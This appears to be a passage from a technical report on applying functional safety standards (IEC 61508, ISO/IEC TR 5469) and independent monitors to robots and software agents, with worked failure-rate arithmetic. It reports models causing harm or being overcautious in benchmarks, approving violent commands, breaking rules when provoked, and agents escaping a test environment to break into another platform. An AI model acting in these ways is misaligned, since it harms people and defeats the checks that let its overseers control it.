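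Logging everything is also a burden for a robot with cameras. Four cameras that each record 5 megabits per second produce about 72 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, or roughly 16 terabytes over 220 working days, and they film everyone in the shop. Machinery law does not require the maker to keep such a record for the planning model, because the law's requirement to keep records of decisions for one year covers only software-based safety systems.

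## Safety functions and integrity levels

Machinery law's one-year record-keeping rule applies to the software that stops the workshop robot near people, but not to the model that plans its work. Functional safety standards have a similar limit. They set out how reliable a protective function must be and how engineers can prove that reliability. This works well for a function that somebody can describe exactly, such as "stop when a person comes within a metre", but badly for "handle dangerous things sensibly", which is what the joiner needs from the model.

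### From a hazard to a required level

IEC 61508 covers the whole life of a safety system, from the first concept to its removal, in 16 phases, which Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains for engineering students in Norway. For the palletiser, the main steps are these:

1. **Define the equipment.** The integrator describes the arm, the conveyor and their ordinary controls. It leaves out the safety systems, because engineers add those only once they know the hazards.
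2. **Analyse the hazards.** The integrator asks what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The arm could hit a worker who has gone in to free a carton.
3. **Allocate safety functions.** The integrator compares this risk with the risk it can tolerate and divides the necessary reduction among protective measures. The fence provides some of it. The rest falls to a safety function, which cuts the arm's power when the gate opens.
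4. **Choose a level.** The more risk the function has to remove, the higher its safety integrity level (SIL).
5. **Design.** Engineers write a specification of the function and its level, then build the hardware and software to match.
6. **Prove it.** Engineers calculate the failure rate, test the function and have independent people review the work. Once the palletiser is running, its owner keeps recording failures and checks that the figures still hold.

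The standard's definition ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event", so an integrity level belongs to a function and not to a machine. The workshop robot's stop function can be rated SIL 2, but the robot as a whole cannot.

Suppose the integrator choosing a level for the gate switch will tolerate one serious injury in 10,000 years of operation, and expects one in ten dangerous failures of the switch to injure someone. The switch may then fail dangerously once in 1,000 years. At 4,000 working hours a year, that is once in 4 million hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the range for SIL 2.

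| Level | Used on demand: chance of failing when needed | Used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column is for functions that are needed less than once a year on average, such as a valve that closes when a tank is about to overflow. If the tank would otherwise overflow every two years and the valve fails once in 200 demands, the tank will overflow about once in 400 years. The right-hand column applies to the palletiser's gate, which workers open every week, and to functions that run all the time. Railway signalling depends on SIL 4, though some industries regard that level as unrealistic.

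Machine builders often use ISO 13849 instead. It was already in wide use when a machinery standard closer to IEC 61508 appeared. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from level a (up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours) to level e (fewer than one in 10 million hours). Level d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2. Engineers find the required level by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. For the palletiser, the injury could be serious, exposure is rare and escape is unlikely, which gives level d.

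Those questions are easy to answer for the workshop robot's scanner, because a moving robot can hit a person whatever its task. But they are hard to answer for the way the robot handles objects, because the maker doesn't know whether the owner will ask for a cup of water or acid. The maker could assume acid every time, but the model would then need a very high integrity level for every movement.

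### Random and systematic failures

Hardware wears out at times that nobody can predict individually but that engineers can predict on average. This makes random hardware failures calculable. For a single component whose dangerous faults stay hidden until someone tests it, the average chance that it is broken when needed is roughly

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

where PFD is the probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. If a valve develops one such fault per million hours and the owner tests it once a year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, within SIL 2. Testing twice a year halves it. A second valve reduces it much further, provided that the two do not fail for the same reason.

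Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or maintenance. A program that uses the wrong stopping distance will fail every time the same situation arises, and a second computer running the same program will fail too. There is no wear rate from which to calculate the probability of failure. Only a change to the design or the process can remove the fault.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by prescribing methods. Its tables grade each technique for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". For example, programming languages with strict checks on data types are highly recommended at every level, while automated checks for error-prone code are highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. Manufacturers turn these recommendations into rules for their customers. According to Lundteigen, the safety manual for one ABB industrial controller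 bans loops in safety programs written in a common text-based language. A SIL therefore represents both a failure rate and how much care was taken in development.

If the workshop robot's model mistakes solvent for water, the failure is systematic, because it comes from how the model learned and recurs whenever the model gets the same picture with the same settings. Engineers can't look for the faulty line of code, because there isn't one. They could still treat the mistakes statistically, since the pictures vary from shop to shop. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) notes that using statistics to evaluate safety-related software is controversial, and that the methods in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

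Safety engineers have come to trust an unfamiliar technology before. In the 1980s, many doubted that programmable controllers could replace relays, the simple electrical switches that then carried out safety logic. They objected that software was opaque, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that people could change it too easily. Industry spent much of the 1990s working out acceptable methods, and the first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998. However, engineers could check those controllers' programs against written specifications, which do not exist for most of what a general-purpose model does.

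### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The current edition, from 2010, has one row on AI in its software tables, headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the rating as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" above it. The row covers using AI to correct faults, not machine learning in general. Engineers can still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

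Lundteigen nevertheless concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The stronger support for that view comes from four properties that the standard expects of safety software:

- The specification is correct, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data.
- The design is free of inherent faults, but nobody can review a trained model as they would review code.
- The software is simple and understandable, which a large neural network is not.
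- The behaviour is predictable, but a model may respond unexpectedly to situations missing from its training data.

A maker could try to show the same properties by other means. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, acknowledges a gap between AI methods and those that conventional safety standards recommend, and calls for alternative safety arguments to fill it. This approach is reasonable for a narrow function, but the maker still has to specify the function.

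The IEC closed the vote on the main parts of the third edition of IEC 61508 on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, from The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the changes to Part 1, but the related requirements cover only the hazard analysis and references to outside guidance.

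According to IEC, the new software part will have a separate annex on "data driven systems". The annex may be less relevant than it sounds, because the 2010 edition used the term for systems that engineers configure with tables of data. The new part also adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), which matter for any model whose supplier keeps updating it.

### Proving a failure rate by testing

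If engineers can't prove that a model is safe by inspecting it, they could run it for long enough without a dangerous failure. Suppose the true rate is λ dangerous failures per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system at that rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

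e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 125 days running day and night, or 375 days running eight hours a day. A single dangerous failure raises the total to about 4.7 million hours, even if it happened by chance.

The calculation for functions used on demand is similar. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so engineers need about 3 / p trials. The table shows the testing needed to get just below the upper limit of each level.

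| Level | Hours without a dangerous failure | Time for 1,000 robots running nonstop | Trials without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 12.5 days | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 125 days | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3.4 years | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34 years | About 30,000 |

These numbers are large but could be reached in some cases. A robot maker could test an emergency stop 3,000 times, and a large company could run 3 million hours in simulation, though it would have to show that the simulator was realistic enough.

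The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the workshop robot fails dangerously in one of every 50 requests that involve a chemical, and never otherwise. In a joinery, one request in 1,000 involves a chemical, so the robot fails dangerously once in 50,000 requests. If the maker runs 3,000 trials there, it has a 94% chance of seeing no dangerous failure, in which case it would claim a rate below one in 1,000. It then sells the same robot to a paint shop, where one request in five involves a chemical, so the rate is one in 250. At 30 requests a day, the paint shop has a dangerous failure about every eight days.

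The maker's test was sound for the joinery, but the failure rate it measured depended on both the robot and the joinery. Because the robot can be given any task, the maker can't know the next customer's mix of tasks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, treats the similarity between test data and real data as a key assumption behind any such statistics. It suggests including rare but serious events more often in the tests, which helps with known dangers such as chemicals but not with dangers that nobody has listed.

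IEC 61508 also lets engineers use an element's record in earlier service as evidence, but only if the earlier conditions were the same or similar enough. A gate switch that worked in a bakery will probably work in a car plant, but a robot's safe record in a thousand joineries is much weaker evidence that it will be safe in a paint shop.

ISO/IEC warns that when a model keeps improving, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the earlier evidence. If the maker releases a new model every 30 days, 1,000 robots running nonstop collect only 720,000 hours on each version. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours show only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The maker therefore cannot reach SIL 2 this way, however many years its robots run, unless it runs more robots or updates them less often.

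With ordinary software, engineers can often retest only the parts that a change affects. ISO/IEC explains that this is harder with machine learning because adding training data to fix one danger may alter how the model deals with others, and developers cannot test each fix separately. A fix that stops a robot from mistaking solvent for water might make it worse at recognising paint thinner. The maker can run a fixed set of trials on every version at little cost, but these cover only the situations it thought to include.

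### Failing a task and failing dangerously

Published results for AI agents mostly measure whether the agents complete tasks. For example, a paper might report that a language model controlling a simulated humanoid robot completed its task in 61 of 100 test episodes.

Failing a task is different from endangering someone, so comparing a 39% task failure rate with the failure rate allowed for a safety function is misleading, even though 39% would be far too high for a safety function.

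| | The robot completes the task | The robot does not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody is in danger** | It brings the drill | It cannot find the drill and stops |
| **Somebody is in danger** | It clears the bench by putting solvent above the heater | It drops a running drill beside the joiner |

A robot that stands still whenever it is unsure might be very safe but would score badly on tasks. If it always cleared the bench instead, it would score well, and placing the solvent above the heater would count as a success. To turn 61 out of 100 into a safety figure, someone would have to check all 100 episodes for danger, including the successful ones.

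A test with 100 episodes cannot measure a failure rate as low as SIL 1 requires. Even if none of the episodes had been dangerous, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3 in 100 are. The workshop robot gets 30 requests in an eight-hour day, so a 3% rate would mean about 0.11 dangerous failures an hour, roughly 11,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To meet that limit, the robot could fail dangerously in no more than one request in 375,000.

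METR, an independent evaluator, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the results are more relevant to the office agent than to the robot.

A 50% threshold is useful for tracking what agents can do, but a safety function at the bottom of SIL 1 must work nine times out of ten when it is needed, and a SIL 3 function at least 999 times out of 1,000. The longer horizon also does not measure how often agents do harm, whether they fail or succeed. More capable models may be safer because they recognise more hazards, but owners also give them harder jobs and watch them less closely.

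*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. It recommends measuring directly whether an agent follows its rules and whether its goals drift, instead of inferring this from completed tasks. It also outlines a path towards graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry. Its definition of reliability refers to a system's intended operating conditions, so a certificate for the workshop robot would have the same problem as the joinery trials.

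### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for deciding how far existing functional safety standards can cover a piece of AI. The usage level depends on how the AI affects a safety function, and the class depends on how well engineers can apply existing standards to the technology. The table applies the usage levels to the workshop robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
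|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make decisions automatically | Camera that recognises people and stops the robot |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Program that reports a dirty scanner lens |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a function that can decide automatically | Tool that helps write the stop program |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that cannot | Tool that helps write the lens report |
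| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Model whose driving determines how often the scanner must stop the robot |
| D | Works outside it and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | Program that sorts old photographs on another computer |

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing standards. A simple formula whose values an engineer chose and checked would qualify. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Class III covers AI for which existing standards are not enough and engineers cannot identify such methods.

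The requirements depend on both the usage level and the class. At usage level D, existing standards are enough for any class. At all other levels, a Class I system can follow existing standards and a Class II system needs extra measures. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no suitable set of methods when it published the scheme in January 2024. Learning during operation is also acceptable only at level D, which makes the scheme stricter than machinery law, where safety functions can keep learning if a notified body has examined them.

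KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, written about a draft of the report, objects that the scheme's usage levels ignore the actual risk of the application, and that its classes depend on standards, which do not yet address AI, rather than on features of the technology. Both objections still apply to the published version. The workshop robot's model has the same usage level whether it carries pencils or petrol, and "Class III" describes the state of engineering knowledge as much as the model itself. The scheme is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it is still useful to a maker who wants to know whether accepted methods exist.

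Ladkin makes a different criticism, that the report describes AI as a source of knowledge that ordinary software consults, although in some systems a neural network directly influences the controls. Ladkin's example is a NASA test aircraft on which a network adapted the flight controls to compensate for damage. An agent that chooses its own next step is more like that network than a source of knowledge. The criticism is only partly fair, because the report also discusses AI controllers that other software keeps within limits.

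A technical report gives guidance but cannot set requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to do so. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. Its scope is essentially that of TR 5469: AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It applies to all kinds of AI, with specific detail on machine learning. According to ISO/IEC, the examples were still at the committee draft stage when their comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Even when finished, the specification will not by itself give a manufacturer the presumption of conformity that comes with a European harmonised standard.

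### Where the workshop robot's model fits

A camera that detects people could probably qualify for Class II, at usage level A1. "Detect everyone" is hard to specify, since people kneel, use wheelchairs and carry boards in front of their faces. But according to ISO/IEC, existing standards already break person detection down into functions that engineers can specify and trace. The report suggests four questions about the test data for such a system:

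1. Does the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis?
2. Does it cover all reasonable variations of each one?
3. Is there enough of it, and is it diverse enough?
4. Do the results stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter?

A maker could work through these questions for the camera. For the planning model, it would be unable to answer the first, because the hazard analysis for "general assistance in a workshop" has no complete list of scenarios. ISO/IEC notes that a vague specification makes it hard even to define a tolerable level of safety, since the safety function depends on the specification. The planning model therefore probably belongs in Class III, at least while its job is open-ended.

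The model's usage level depends on what the maker expects from it. If the scanner alone protects people from collisions, the model is outside that safety function but still affects how often the scanner has to act. A model that keeps driving towards people makes a scanner failure more likely to hurt someone. The model is therefore at level C, where ISO/IEC offers no accepted methods for Class III. The maker could aim for level D by separating the scanner from the model and designing the scanner for the worst driving the model could produce.

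The scanner does not reduce the risk from the solvent. If the maker relies on the model to keep flammable things away from heat, the model moves to level A1, for which there are again no accepted methods. The model's memory would cause a further problem if the notes it keeps about the shop count as learning during operation. As under machinery law, the maker can avoid these problems by not relying on the model, but the solvent then needs some other safeguard.

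The office agent mostly falls outside functional safety, which deals with harm from equipment to people, property and the environment, not with losses such as paying a bad supplier. With the factory login, the agent can restart the line while a worker is inside, which affects how often the worker's life depends on the gate switch. This makes the agent relevant to the palletiser's safety function and would put it at level C too, even though its maker may never have heard of the palletiser. The integrator chose SIL 2 for the switch on the assumption that one failure in ten would injure someone. If the agent restarts the line more often than people did, that assumption may no longer hold, and the required level may rise.

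## Protective systems around an agent

The workshop robot's planning model probably cannot earn an integrity level while its job is open-ended. Its maker could leave the model uncertified and certify a simple system that limits what the robot does, whatever the model decides. The laser scanner already does this very well for collisions, but many of the harms a general-purpose agent can cause do not show up in anything a simple system can measure. If the method worked for every kind of harm, nobody would have to define the robot's task before the sale, and the third step of the argument against the existing rules would fail.

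### An untrusted controller and a simple monitor

The design has three parts:

- An untrusted controller, here the planning model, sends movement commands. Engineers assume that it may send the worst possible command at any moment.
- An independent monitor, with its own sensors and processor, measures something simple, such as the distance to the nearest person, and compares it with a fixed limit.
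- When the measurement passes the limit, the monitor puts the robot into a safe state, such as standstill with the power cut.

The monitor can qualify for an integrity level because engineers can state its whole function in one sentence: it stops the wheels and the arm when a person comes within a certain distance. They can check the short program against that sentence, calculate how often the hardware will fail, and test the stop thousands of times, all without understanding the model. The evidence stays valid even if the maker releases a new model every month, provided that the robot's top speed, brakes and maximum load don't change.

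The monitor must be separate from the model. The model must not be able to change the scanner's settings, the scanner must cut the power through its own circuit, and a broken scanner must stop the robot. The control measures in ISO/IEC TR 5469 include such a design, "a supervision function with constraints", which keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits.

Relying on the model itself to stop the robot does not meet these conditions. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes such stopping as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It is a useful extra layer of protection, but the workshop robot would still need its scanner.

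### How far away the robot must stop

Suppose the workshop robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then stops in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration. A person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that machinery standards usually assume. The scanner must trigger the stop while the person is still at least this far away:

S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + v_r × t_s / 2 + m

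Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_s is the stopping time and m is a safety margin. The margin covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach into the scanner's field before the scanner detects it.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
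| The robot moves while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot moves while it brakes, at half its speed on average | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Margins | | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The robot must therefore begin stopping when the person is about 1.1 metres away. ISO published a formula with these parts in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, and later merged that specification into ISO 10218. ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of an arm on a moving base, so the workshop robot's maker would have to justify using the formula.

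The formula does not depend on the task. The same 1.1 metres protects a person whether the robot is fetching a drill, sweeping or following a plan that nobody anticipated. The maker only has to use worst-case values, such as the stopping time with the heaviest load, and allow for what the robot carries. If a board sticks out a metre in front, the robot has to stop when its body is 2.1 metres from the person.

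The limit also blocks some harmless work. A robot that stops 1.1 metres from people cannot hand anyone a drill. If it slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, the distance shrinks to about 0.5 metres, which is still too far for a comfortable handover. The robot could put the drill on the bench and back away, or the maker could allow contact at low speed and cap the force. Allowing contact would not be suitable when the gripper holds a sharp tool such as a chisel.

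### Harms that speed, force and distance miss

The robot can keep to every limit on speed, force and distance and still poison someone. Suppose a visitor to the workshop asks for a drink, and the robot fills a cup from a bottle of bleach. It drives slowly, grips the cup gently, puts it on a table and withdraws to two metres before the visitor drinks the bleach.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. Suppose the joiner asks the robot to turn on a heater and then tidy up, and the robot drapes a cloth over the heater. If a monitor cuts the robot's power, the heater stays on and the cloth still catches fire. The safe action is to remove the cloth, which requires a working robot. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) makes the same objection to runtime guardrails for household robots. These guardrails can block an explicitly dangerous step, but they struggle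 when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops as the room changes, because the robot then has to remove the hazard and finish the job safely.

A monitor that could prevent these harms would have to recognise bleach or notice that a heater is on. So far, only large trained models can do this across many situations, and they are much like the model the monitor would supervise. The protection would therefore depend on how reliably such models recognise danger.

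### What experiments show about robots and danger

In early tests, models answered questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, part of which draws on hospital reports of real injuries. Two leading models scored about 90% on that part, compared with 49% for random answers.

Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, showed how much the score depends on the form of the question. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used American emergency-department reports to write 319 scenarios and generate 287 short videos, and had people label the dangers. They also made 164 pairs, each with an image and a rule about the robot's own limits, such as the heaviest load it can lift.

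Given scenarios as text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named the likely injury 92% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% when judging whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate on video than on text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. When asked to point to objects that the robot could handle within its limits, models violated those limits in 39% to 75% of cases.

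Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. That is good for a general model but far too imprecise to replace the scanner, because a person walks 0.8 metres in half a second.

These models are now more than a year old. In November 2026, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested current ones on controlling a simulated robot arm in *Look Before You Jump In*. They built 91 household scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the way of the door, so the only safe response is to refuse. Twelve models chose movements from camera images, as the workshop robot does, and the simulator recorded whether the dangerous situation occurred. Chang and colleagues also asked each model, without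 giving it control of the robot, whether the same instruction was risky.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused for safety reasons when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |

In the remaining episodes the robot neither refused for safety reasons nor caused the harm, usually because it failed at the task.

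Poisoning, the category closest to the bleach example, had the worst results. The tasks asked the robot to put closed bottles of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models refused in 7% of these episodes and caused harm in 61%. In about half of the harmful episodes across all categories, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The models could often identify the danger when asked about it but did not check for it while carrying out a task.

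A refusal in these scenes works like a safety function used on demand, so the harm rates can be compared with integrity levels. At SIL 1, the lowest level, a function may fail at most one time in ten. The best model caused harm about one time in four. The comparison is rough, because Chang and colleagues chose dangerous scenes and set the models to reason only briefly. The simulator also recorded dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, rather than actual fires. Even so, the best model is not yet a substitute for a protective device, because it would have to cut its harm rate by more than half to reach SIL 1.

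The model's instructions also matter. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37% to 30% across the twelve models. A robot's maker should include such a reminder because it takes almost no effort, but with harm still at 30%, the maker cannot rely on prompts alone.

Caution also has drawbacks. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks in homes, workplaces and public spaces. For each task, the model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or calling a person. It also had to identify the danger and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all of this right in 56% of the tasks with a single image and 62% of those that followed a robot over time.

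Many of the errors were overly cautious. GPT-6 Astra went ahead in only 6.5% of the single-image tasks that called for some safeguard, but it held back in 42% of those it could safely have done at once. In the simulated household scenes of Chang and colleagues, the same model caused harm 39% of the time. The studies used different scenes, but together they suggest that a maker cannot infer how a robot will act from its model's answers. A workshop owner would soon tire of a robot that hesitates over four in ten harmless requests and might look for a way to switch the caution off.

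### Instructions that are themselves harmful

People may also ask for harmful things on purpose. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), later published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues gave language models written instructions for a robot, some of them violent or unlawful, and asked whether each was acceptable and feasible. Models accepted instructions such as taking away people's mobility aids. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

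A robot could slowly wheel away an empty wheelchair while nobody was within 1.1 metres. The scanner would not stop it, and the wheelchair's owner would be stranded.

Azeem and colleagues also tested for discrimination by putting personal descriptions into otherwise identical prompts. GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for joint work. For every disability tested, it preferred to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner. GPT-3.5 also predicted that autistic people would want a robot to stay far away, and another model, Mistral 7B, predicted the same for Jewish people. A robot that followed these predictions would keep more than the required separation distance from these groups, so it would be safer by the formula but would discriminate against them.

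The study counted a model as unsafe if it approved even one harmful instruction. That rule is sensible for finding problems, but it does not give a failure rate. The models are also several generations old, and no robot moved in the tests. The study is therefore better evidence that this type of harm exists than of how often today's robots would cause it.

### Replacing judgement with simple limits

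The maker can restate some of these dangers in terms that a simple monitor can measure. The joiner could mark the heater on the robot's map, and a separate controller could stop the gripper from opening within two metres of it. Engineers could certify that function much as they certify the scanner, because it depends only on position. It would have prevented the solvent fire without anyone having to recognise the solvent.

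The joiner could also put electronic tags on permitted objects, and a reader in the gripper could stop the robot from gripping anything without a valid tag. The robot could then carry tagged tools and closed glue bottles, but not an untagged bottle of bleach.

Both limits make the robot less useful, since it could no longer put a cup of coffee on the shelf above the heater or pick up a screw that someone has dropped. They also depend on the owner, who has to mark each new heater and must not refill a tagged bottle with something else. Both work only for hazards that someone has thought of in advance, so they suit a robot in a shop with a short list of dangers better than one that moves between unfamiliar places.

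### Software guardrails and machine guards

For software agents, the closest equivalent to a fence is a check between the agent and its tools. Hong and colleagues distinguish symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary program code, from neural guardrails, which use another AI model to judge each action. Neural guardrails can interpret vague rules but only make violations less likely, while symbolic guardrails can rule them out. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

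Hong and colleagues examined the rules for three domain-specific agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%, and nearly all of these needed only simple checks. The other 33 rules covered things like tone, made-up information and common sense. Code cannot reliably determine whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation, though a developer could replace the rule with a cruder one that checks for the word "compensation".

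They then ran the agents with and without the checks. Without them, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their instructions stated the rules. The highest rate came from tests in which simulated users tried to provoke violations. With the checks, the rate was zero by design, because the code rejected every such action. The agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, while the airline agent's gain with GPT-5, from 68% to 70%, could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the rule and can try something else.

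The figure of zero applies only to the rules that code can enforce, and a language model generated one of the three sets of rules because the medical benchmark had none. The result is still strong evidence that a company can rule out many specific failures of an agent with a fixed job.

It is far more difficult to list checkable rules for general-purpose agents because their tasks are open-ended. Someone could write new rules for every task, but if a model writes them, the rules will reintroduce its mistakes, and few users could write them precisely enough themselves. The joiner who had to assess every new job for the workshop robot faced the same problem. Hong and colleagues conclude that domain-specific agents are more promising for commercial use and that general-purpose ones remain too risky.

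For the office agent, that conclusion is too broad in one respect. Some limits hold for any task, as the separation distance does. If the bank caps the agent's payments at 500 euros each and 2,000 euros a month, the agent cannot exceed those limits, whether it is buying packaging or has misunderstood an email. The bank's computer enforces the caps, so they hold even if the agent's own software fails.

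But the cap does not cover an email that promises to buy 50,000 euros' worth of boxes. As with the bleach in the cup, the harm comes from what the email means. Code can limit how many emails the agent sends and to whom, but it cannot reliably tell a polite enquiry from a binding order.

Browser use also makes an agent's actions harder to check. The airline's agent can cancel a ticket only through one tool, so one check is enough. The office agent can click any button on any website, and the same click may open a picture on one page and accept a contract on another. A check on clicks would have to interpret every page, which again requires a model.

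Unlike a robot arm behind a fence, an AI agent may also look for gaps in its guardrails. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test acted outside their test environment and broke into another company's platform, according to an investigation by METR. A guardrail therefore needs the same independence as the scanner. It should run on a system the agent cannot change, and the agent should have no other route to the tools the guardrail protects.

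### Actions that nobody can undo

Cutting the workshop robot's power usually prevents a collision, because the arm must keep moving to hit someone. Cutting off the office agent prevents only its next action, and by then a payment may already be in a supplier's account or a customer may already have read a message. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can build up over an agent's repeated steps and that some actions are irreversible. Digital actions often leave no safe state to return to, so protection has to come before the action.

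| Action | What remains after the agent stops | Protection before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier | The money has gone, and recovering it may need the supplier's consent | Caps, approved payees, delayed release |
| Sends an email | The recipient may have read or forwarded it | A waiting period in the outbox |
| Deletes a file | The file is lost unless a backup exists | A recycle bin that the agent cannot empty |
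| Accepts a contract on a website | The firm may be bound by it | No access to sites where the agent could accept one |

A delay gives digital actions something like a stopping distance. The number of harmful actions that get through is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time the firm needs to notice the problem and cut off access:

N = r × (t_n + t_c)

Suppose the agent sends two emails a minute, an employee takes 30 minutes to notice that they contain false prices, and cutting off access takes another 5 minutes. By then 70 emails have gone out. If the firm's mail server holds every message for 40 minutes, and the employee can delete the messages waiting there, none of them leaves. But the hold also delays every correct message, and it won't stop the earliest false ones if the employee takes an hour to notice. The firm could also have an employee approve each action, but that only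 helps if the employee reads what they approve.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. If the agent cancels the old packaging supplier and someone shuts it down before it orders from the new one, the firm may run out of boxes. A developer can reduce this risk by making the agent place the new order first, if the developer knows that the two steps belong together. When the agent has planned the task itself, nobody may know that the steps are linked until something goes wrong.

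With the factory login, some actions have a safe state, because the conveyor can stop. The palletiser's gate switch cuts the arm's power whether a person or the agent restarted the line. But switching off the agent leaves the conveyor running at the last speed the agent set. The factory should therefore set its control software to return the line to a safe speed, or stop it, whenever the agent disconnects.

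## Human supervision and automation bias

Simple limits such as guards and payment caps let through a cup of bleach, or an email that commits the firm to 50,000 euros' worth of boxes. A person watching might catch both, and EU law relies to some extent on such supervision. But people are poor at supervising machines that usually work, and a general-purpose agent is harder to supervise than most of the machines psychologists have studied.

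### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, which very probably includes the workshop robot, to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function gives a person information and alerts from a distance and lets them only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is off. The workshop robot's supervisory function could be an app on the joiner's phone.

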